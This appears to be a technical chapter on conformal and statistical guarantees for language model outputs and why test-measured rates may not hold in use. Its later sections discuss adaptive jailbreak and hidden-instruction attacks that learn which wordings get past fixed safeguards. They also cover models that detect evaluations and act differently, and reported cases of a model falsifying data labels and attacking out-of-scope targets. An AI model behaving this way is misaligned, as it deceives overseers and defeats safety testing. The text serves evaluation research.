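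### Guarantees that depend on the prompt

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tried to make the filter's reliability more even across topics and to keep more of the text. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 8,516 short biographies and compared the results by the subjects' Wikipedia page views. When they used one threshold for everyone, the filtered biographies were substantially less reliable for people with fewer views, whom the model had probably seen less often in training.

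Their first change is to let the threshold vary with features of the prompt, such as its topic. They fit the threshold by quantile regression. For a 90% target, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit the fitted threshold is below an answer's safe threshold and 0.1 for each unit it is above. The total penalty for a group of similar prompts is lowest when about 90% of their safe thresholds are at or below the fitted one. The guarantee then holds within each group, not just overall. In the biographies, the new filter kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

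Someone has to choose the groups in advance, and prompts within a group can still differ. A guarantee for every individual prompt would need strong assumptions about the data or a filter that deletes almost everything.

The second change is to vary the promised probability by prompt. Cherian and colleagues use separate data to estimate the highest probability they can promise for each prompt while keeping at least 70% of the claims. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, the filter deleted nearly the whole answer at a fixed level of 90%, but kept almost all of it at 63%.

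These promised probabilities are calibrated, so among answers promised a 70% to 80% chance of being entirely true, 70% to 80% are. This holds on average within each chosen group. In tests on medical questions, the promised probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%, and the filter kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers. The user gets more text but also more risk, since 37% of answers with a promised probability of 63% can contain a false claim. That risk may be acceptable to a doctor who will check the answer, but not to a patient who will act on it.

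Better scores let the filter keep more claims without weakening the guarantee. Cherian and colleagues learned a weighted combination of four scores, including the count of supporting samples and the model's own rating of each claim. On the medical questions, with the guarantee level fixed at 90%, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%, so the filter still removed about three-fifths of them.

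For the biographies, the scores were worse at predicting whether a claim was true, so the main tests allowed up to three false claims per answer. The labels again limit what the guarantee means. For the medical questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled each claim by whether a reference answer supported it, and a language model had written some of the reference answers.

### Tests with reference texts and false claims

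Chen and colleagues tested the filter on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system gives the model a reference text along with the question. They assumed that the retrieved text always contained enough information to answer. The tests used biographies of 601 people with their Wikipedia pages, 1,050 competition mathematics problems with background notes, and 1,000 search questions with a relevant passage. The tests included 13 open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families, ranging from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. The model gpt-5-nano split, joined and labelled the claims.

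The usual measure of factuality is the share of answers with no false claims, including empty answers. Chen and colleagues added four measures to show whether the answers were still useful:

- **Non-empty rate** is the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- **Non-vacuous factuality** is the share of non-empty answers that are entirely true.
- **Sufficient correctness** is the share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question.
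- **Conditional sufficient correctness** covers only answers that had enough correct information before filtering, which separates damage done by the filter from weaknesses in the original answers.

Suppose a filter removes all the text from 60% of answers, and half of the remaining answers are entirely true. The usual measure counts empty answers as free of false claims, so the filter scores 80% and meets an 80% target. But a user who receives any text has a 50% chance of reading something false.

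At high targets, every scoring method kept only a limited share of the true claims, and empty or uninformative answers made the output much less useful. Larger scoring models did not reliably help. At a 95% target, Qwen3-0.6B preserved useful answers as well as Qwen3-32B on all three datasets. On the biographies, a 184-million-parameter model trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or beat the language models with far less computation. On the mathematics problems, filtering with language model scores kept more true claims.

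The filter also failed when the calibration answers came from a different model than the answers being filtered. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 answers and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B. Factuality could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large for mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target in this test, but they removed many more true claims and missed the target with other models.

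In a harsher test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones. They had a language model write each replacement to resemble a mistake it might make, and kept only those the model judged it could have written itself. As the share of false claims rose, factuality fell sharply, to well below the target. A single surviving false claim makes the whole answer fail, so answers with more false claims are more likely to fail. If a filter catches each inserted claim 80% of the time, independently, an answer with one fails 20% of the time and an answer with five fails 67% of the time.

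This result does not contradict the theorem, because the altered answers were no longer exchangeable with the calibration answers. The inserted claims were deliberately hard to detect, so ordinary use may be less demanding. Chen and colleagues then added false claims to the calibration answers too. When the share of false claims added was at least as high as in the test, factuality returned to the target, but the filter left many more answers empty. The scores could not separate these false claims from true ones, so a threshold high enough to remove the false claims also removed most of the true ones.

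### Certifying the start of a solution

Deleting a claim from a biography usually leaves the others intact, but a step in a calculation may depend on every step before it. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, therefore keep an unbroken run of steps from the beginning of a solution. Their method, CROP, gives each step a risk score and cuts the solution just before the first step that scores above a threshold. A calibration solution fails if its kept part includes a step labelled as wrong, and CROP uses the highest threshold at which the number of failures satisfies the previous section's rule. With 99 calibration solutions and a target of 5%, at most four may fail. The proof works because raising the threshold never shortens the kept part, so a solution that fails at one threshold also fails at every higher one.

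In one example, a boy has 90 cards, 40 of them water cards. He loses eight water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the task is to find the percentage of his cards that are now water cards. The solution correctly calculated that 32 water cards remained, but gave the new total as 104 because it did not subtract the eight lost cards. CROP cut the solution before this mistake. Another model continued from the kept steps and reached the right answer, 33%.

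The main tests used 2,819 solutions to arithmetic and grade-school mathematics problems, and 402 of the solutions had a step labelled as wrong. With a 5% risk target, CROP kept 97.2% of the arithmetic steps, compared with 95.8% for a method that keeps or discards whole solutions. On the grade-school problems, CROP kept 81.6% of the steps and the other method kept 77.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

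Cheung and colleagues also had four models finish the problems. They compared four starting points: the steps CROP kept, the question alone, the full solution, and the output of the all-or-nothing method. Starting from CROP's steps beat the best alternative by 1 to 5.5 percentage points in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and did worse by about 1 point in the other three.

The results depended heavily on where the solution was cut. Among solutions with a wrong final answer and a labelled error, cutting at or before the first error made the new answer correct about 6 percentage points more often than starting from the question alone. When the kept part included the error, accuracy was 20 points below that baseline. Continuing from a certified beginning that contains a mistake can therefore be worse than starting from the question alone.

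The certificate covers only the labels on the kept steps, so it does not guarantee that the steps or the final answer are true. A stronger language model labelled the grade-school solutions, and the arithmetic labels combined a model's judgement with automatic checks. The dataset's creators did not report how often the labels were wrong.

### Limits on unsafe text during generation

A system can also check text while the model is still writing it. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a guardrail, a model trained to detect unsafe content. The risk score of a text is 1 minus the probability that the guardrail gives to "safe". Whenever the model finishes a claim, usually at a full stop or a new line, the guardrail scores the text so far. If the risk score is too high, the system goes back to the end of the previous claim and tries again. After too many retries, it randomly changes the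 model's stored calculations to get more varied text.

Retrying only the latest claim when the guardrail rejects it can produce a different distribution of answers from writing whole answers and discarding the rejected ones, although Kang and colleagues state that the two distributions are the same under certain assumptions. For example, suppose a model begins with claim A or claim B equally often. The guardrail accepts both, but then accepts every continuation of A and only a tenth of the continuations of B. If we discard whole answers, 91% of the accepted ones begin with A. If we retry only the latest claim, 50% do, because the first claim is never revised once accepted. Retrying claim by claim is faster, but it more often keeps beginnings whose continuations are likely to be rejected.

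To certify a limit on risk, Kang and colleagues run the system on a set of calibration prompts, average the risk scores, and add a margin calculated from sharper versions of Hoeffding's inequality. If all N scores were zero, the limit at 95% confidence would be about 3/N, as in the rule of three. The proof bounds only the average score, although the theorem's wording suggests that most individual outputs fall below the limit. An average of 1% could mean that one output in 100 has a risk score of 100%.

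The system was tested on two collections of harmful requests, with added text designed to defeat the safety training of Llama models. It had the lowest average risk score of the six methods compared. Its faster version took less than 5 seconds per answer, while generating ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds.

This comparison favours the new system because the same guardrail triggers retries and produces the risk scores. The certificate covers only those scores, so if the guardrail gives a harmful text a score near zero, the system returns the text and it counts as safe. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality. To turn the certificate into a limit on harmful text, people would have to label this system's own outputs, because retrying removes the harmful texts that the guardrail detects and leaves the ones it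 misses.

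## Does a guarantee measured in testing hold in use?

A guarantee measured in testing holds in use only if the prompts, the model and the users' behaviour stay close to those in the test. Freivalds' algorithm doesn't need this condition, because its bound holds for every input. A rate measured on sampled prompts is an average over one population of prompts, so it can change when the population does, even if the system stays the same.

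### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Once the calibration set has fixed a threshold, if the distribution of prompts and their right answers moves by a distance d, the probability that the answer set contains a right answer changes by at most d. This bound still holds after averaging over calibration sets, so a 90% coverage guarantee becomes a guarantee of at least 90% minus d.

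Suppose a system covers 95% of routine prompts and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of the test prompts are routine, coverage in the test is 90%. If only 60% of prompts in use are routine, d is 0.2 and coverage falls to 85%. The lowest coverage possible under the bound is 70%. The first section's split model would reach that level if the prompts it always fails on grew from 10% to 30% of the total.

The bound is much less useful for rare failures. If a test shows that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a shift of only d = 0.01 could raise it to 1.1%. It is also hard to show that d is this small because, by the rule of three, even 3,000 samples can miss a new kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of real use.

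### Inputs fixed in advance and inputs that adapt

The theory of randomized algorithms distinguishes two kinds of adversary. An oblivious adversary chooses all the inputs before seeing any output. An adaptive adversary chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs, which may reveal information about the algorithm's random choices.

Random pivots protect quicksort from anyone who chooses the list before the run. Seeing the pivots from earlier runs doesn't help them, because each run draws new ones. But Doug McIlroy showed in 1999 that an adversary who decides the order of the entries during the run, in response to the program's comparisons, can make even randomized quicksort slow.

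Sketches, which are short summaries of large data sets, are more vulnerable because they reuse the same random choices across queries. A simple sketch estimates the sum of the squares of 1,000 numbers. It gives each position a random sign, +1 or −1, adds up the signed numbers, and squares the total. If the list is fixed before the signs are chosen, the expected result is exactly the sum of squares, because the products of different entries cancel out on average.

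A user who sees the results can work out the signs. A list with a 1 in the first and second positions and zeros elsewhere has a sum of squares of 2, but the sketch gives 4 if the two signs match and 0 if they differ. After 999 such queries, the user knows which positions share a sign. If the user then puts ones in equally many positions of each sign, the sketch will give 0 however large the true answer is.

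Practical sketches average many signed sums, which makes them accurate for lists fixed in advance. In 2013, Moritz Hardt and David Woodruff proved that an adversary who chooses each query using earlier answers can find lists on which any sketch made of weighted sums fails badly, unless the sketch is nearly as long as the data. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the sketch's size.

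Researchers in robust streaming later found ways to protect sketches in some settings. In 2020, Omri Ben-Eliezer, Rajesh Jayaram, Woodruff and Eylon Yogev proposed keeping several independent sketches and publishing a new estimate only when the value has changed by a set factor. The program then retires the sketch it used and switches to an unused one. This works well if the value can change by that factor only a limited number of times, as when a total can only grow.

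A language model's sampler makes fresh random draws for each request, like quicksort, but its weights, safety filters and calibrated thresholds stay the same, like the signs in a sketch. Because these parts are fixed, a user can learn from earlier replies which wordings get past them.

### Users who rephrase and retry

Repeated use can make a rare failure likely even if nobody learns anything. If each try has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one in 10,000 tries is

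1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

If each try independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output in 30,000 tries is about 95%. When the prompts differ, the chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of a bad output for prompt i. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. Their forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and their misuse experiments simulate users who don't adapt.

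Adapting can greatly reduce the number of tries a user needs. Suppose a user starts with a prompt that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and learns enough from each refusal to double the chance on the next try. The user then has a 62% chance of succeeding within 13 tries, about the same as with 10,000 independent tries of the original prompt.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test with a fixed set of adversarial prompts and another with automated attackers that adjust their strategy to the model's replies. The model passes the second test only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks. The security company Gray Swan also tested whether instructions hidden in documents or web pages could redirect the model. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for the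 earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

If attempts on the same scenario are independent, an 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts implies an average of at least 0.6% per attempt. Reporting only the single-attempt rate would therefore have made the system look far safer against a persistent attacker than it was. The soundness of an interactive proof limits every attacker's chance of success, but these results are evidence only about the attackers in the test.

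### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. Suppose it fails on 0.01% of the prompts it takes for tests and 1% of the others. If it recognizes 95% of test prompts and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, it fails about 0.06% of the time in testing and 0.95% of the time in use. Drawing more samples from the same test makes the estimate of the 0.06% more precise but provides no information about the 0.95%. The total variation bound doesn't help either, because the total variation distance between test prompts and real ones is at least 0.9.

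Evidence is growing that models recognize when they are being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean alignment has worsened, since such tests should become more misleading over time. The concern is reasonable, but the scores can't show how large this effect is.

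According to the September card for GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that references to being evaluated appeared in the model's written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. That is a rate of 0.17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10% to 0.27% if only sampling error is counted. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model often showed awareness of being evaluated and the test period was only three days.

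A model may mention that it is being tested without acting on that knowledge, so researchers have tried changing its awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment that removed test-aware statements from a model's reasoning, after which covert behaviour increased. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports a related experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal features linked to recognizing a test. Misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, but the model remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good results.

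Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges, where it sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of the task. The model often considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the test overstates the danger. The institute could not yet tell how much this awareness affected the model's behaviour.

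More realistic tests are a partial remedy. Anthropic rewrote test scenarios to make them more plausible and added a classifier for realism. In an experiment with ten models, both changes reduced signs that the models knew they were being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had GPT-6 Astra continue them with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 runs (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, and the model showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs. Excluding that 9.6% would raise the misbehaviour rate to at most 0.069%, which assumes that none of the excluded runs were flagged. This calculation misses cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so in its reasoning.

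### Model updates and reused calibration data

A model update can invalidate a measured rate even if the prompts stay the same. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with the separate safety classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Versions with all production safeguards refused throughout. This update made the model safer, but one that made it less safe would equally have invalidated a certificate based on the first variant.

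The same applies to any component that affects the scores. Chen and colleagues say that changes to the model that writes the answers, or to the program that splits them into claims, could cause a shift. A certificate should therefore list the versions and settings it covers, and a change to any of them calls for new calibration data.

Developers can also break a guarantee by using the same calibration data to choose a setting and to measure its failure rate. Suppose a developer tries 100 settings on the same 100 examples, and each setting has a true failure rate of 10% and fails independently of the others. The best setting will fail on four or fewer examples about 91% of the time, so the developer may report a failure rate of 4% or less for a system that fails 10% of the time. Settings usually fail on some of the same examples, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

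The simplest remedy is to choose the setting on one set of examples and calibrate the threshold on another. If the developer lists all the settings in advance, a wider margin also works. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points for one setting. Dividing the 5% chance of error among 100 settings widens it to 6.2 points. A margin calculated for a fixed list no longer applies if the developer adds settings after seeing earlier results, because the developer is then unintentionally acting as an adaptive adversary.

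### Reweighting calibration examples

If only the mix of prompts has changed, the old calibration data can still be useful. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to give each calibration example a weight of

w(x) = probability of prompt x in use / probability of x in calibration.

The new threshold is the lowest score for which the examples at or below it have at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new prompt, which is treated as having the highest possible score. This restores 90% coverage if the weights are correct and the relation between prompts and right answers hasn't changed.

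In the earlier example, routine prompts fall from 80% to 60% of the total and hard ones rise from 20% to 40%. Each routine example therefore gets a weight of 0.75 and each hard one a weight of 2. Unequal weights make the threshold less precise, and a standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights). Here 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of 800. If only 10 of the 1,000 were hard, each of those would need a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would fall to 61. If none were hard, weighting could not correct for the change in prompts.

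In practice, nobody knows the probability of each possible prompt. A common workaround is to train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from real ones and convert its odds into weights, but errors in the classifier then cause errors in coverage. Reweighting can't correct for a model update, which changes the scores themselves. It also can't help if the model detects every test, because the calibration set then has no examples of how the model behaves when it doesn't detect one.

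### Giving more weight to similar examples

Non-exchangeable conformal prediction, introduced by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, doesn't require the exact ratio of probabilities. The user chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example, with higher weights for those that seem more relevant. Dividing each weight by 1 plus the sum of all the weights gives a normalized weight vᵢ. For a target error of ε,

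coverage ≥ 1 − ε − sum of vᵢDᵢ.

Here Dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole data set and its distribution after example i and the new case swap places. If the examples are independent, Dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new case. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024) leave out this factor of two when they restate the bound in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, so their version can be too optimistic.

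Suppose we have 1,000 old examples with Dᵢ = 0.2 and 200 recent ones with Dᵢ = 0.02, and the target coverage is 90%. With equal weights, the guaranteed coverage is 73%. Reducing the weight of each old example from 1 to 0.05 raises it to 84%, and dropping the old examples raises it to 88%, though a threshold based on only 200 examples varies more from one calibration set to another. The inequality holds whatever the distances Dᵢ are, but nobody knows them, so a user can't calculate the guaranteed coverage.

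Ulmer and colleagues applied this idea to text one token at a time. At each step, their program finds the 100 stored calibration cases in which the model's internal state was most similar to its current state. It gives closer cases more weight, calculates a threshold, and restricts the next draw to a set of tokens. The method is meant to guarantee that this set contains the next token of a reference text, which is much narrower than guaranteeing that the whole answer is right.

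Their method also departs from the theorem. The proof requires weights that don't depend on the data, but these weights depend on how close each stored case is. The researchers also used the calibration set to tune how quickly the weights fall with distance. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the method's coverage, which has to be measured. With a 90% target, coverage was 82.5% to 91.3% for translation into English and 93.5% to 96.9% for general web text, after calibration on Wikipedia.

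The sets were smaller than those of an earlier conformal method, which on average included at least 94% of the vocabulary in the translation tests. But they still contained 16% to 38% of the vocabulary, far more words than could sensibly come next. When Ulmer and colleagues added noise to the models' internal numbers to simulate a shift, coverage stayed close to the target, and the sets for web text grew considerably. However, they measured coverage by giving the model the reference text up to each token. In free generation, a model continues from its own earlier output, including any mistakes, and there is no reference token to check against.

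António Farinhas and colleagues extended the weighted method from coverage to other kinds of average loss, so the method can limit more than the chance of missing a right answer. The bound still contains the unknown distances.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

Online conformal methods avoid these distances by correcting the threshold after each result. In the version that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, the system starts with a working error level a, and updates it after every prompt:

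new a = a + γ(ε − miss).

Here ε is the target error, γ is the step size, and miss is 1 if the last set contained no right answer and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers a and makes the next set larger, while a success raises a slightly and makes the next set smaller. The set includes every possible answer if a falls to 0 or below, and it is empty if a reaches 1.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T prompts, a changes by γ times the sum of (ε − miss), so

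average miss rate − ε = (first a − last a)/(γT).

Since a can't go far below 0 or above 1, the right side shrinks as T grows. With a target of 10%, a starting level of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the average miss rate over 10,000 prompts must be within about 0.9 percentage points of 10%. The proof uses no probability, so the bound holds for any sequence of prompts, including one chosen by an adaptive adversary, and even if the model is updated.

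The result covers only the long-run average miss rate. At the settings above, 900 successes in a row would raise a from 0.1 to 1, and the system could then miss 112 times in a row before it returned to including every answer. The overall miss rate would be 11%, close to the target, but everyone who used the system during the run of misses would get a set with no right answer. A system could even meet the target by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time.

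For free text, the method also needs an option that covers every possible answer, such as the "everything else" label. Someone must also check after each prompt whether the set contained an acceptable answer. This check is practical when a later event reveals the answer, as with a delivery time. But few users will grade every letter or summary, and if only dissatisfied users respond, the measured miss rate will be wrong. The threshold also changes only after a miss, so the method is unsuitable where a single failure could do serious harm.
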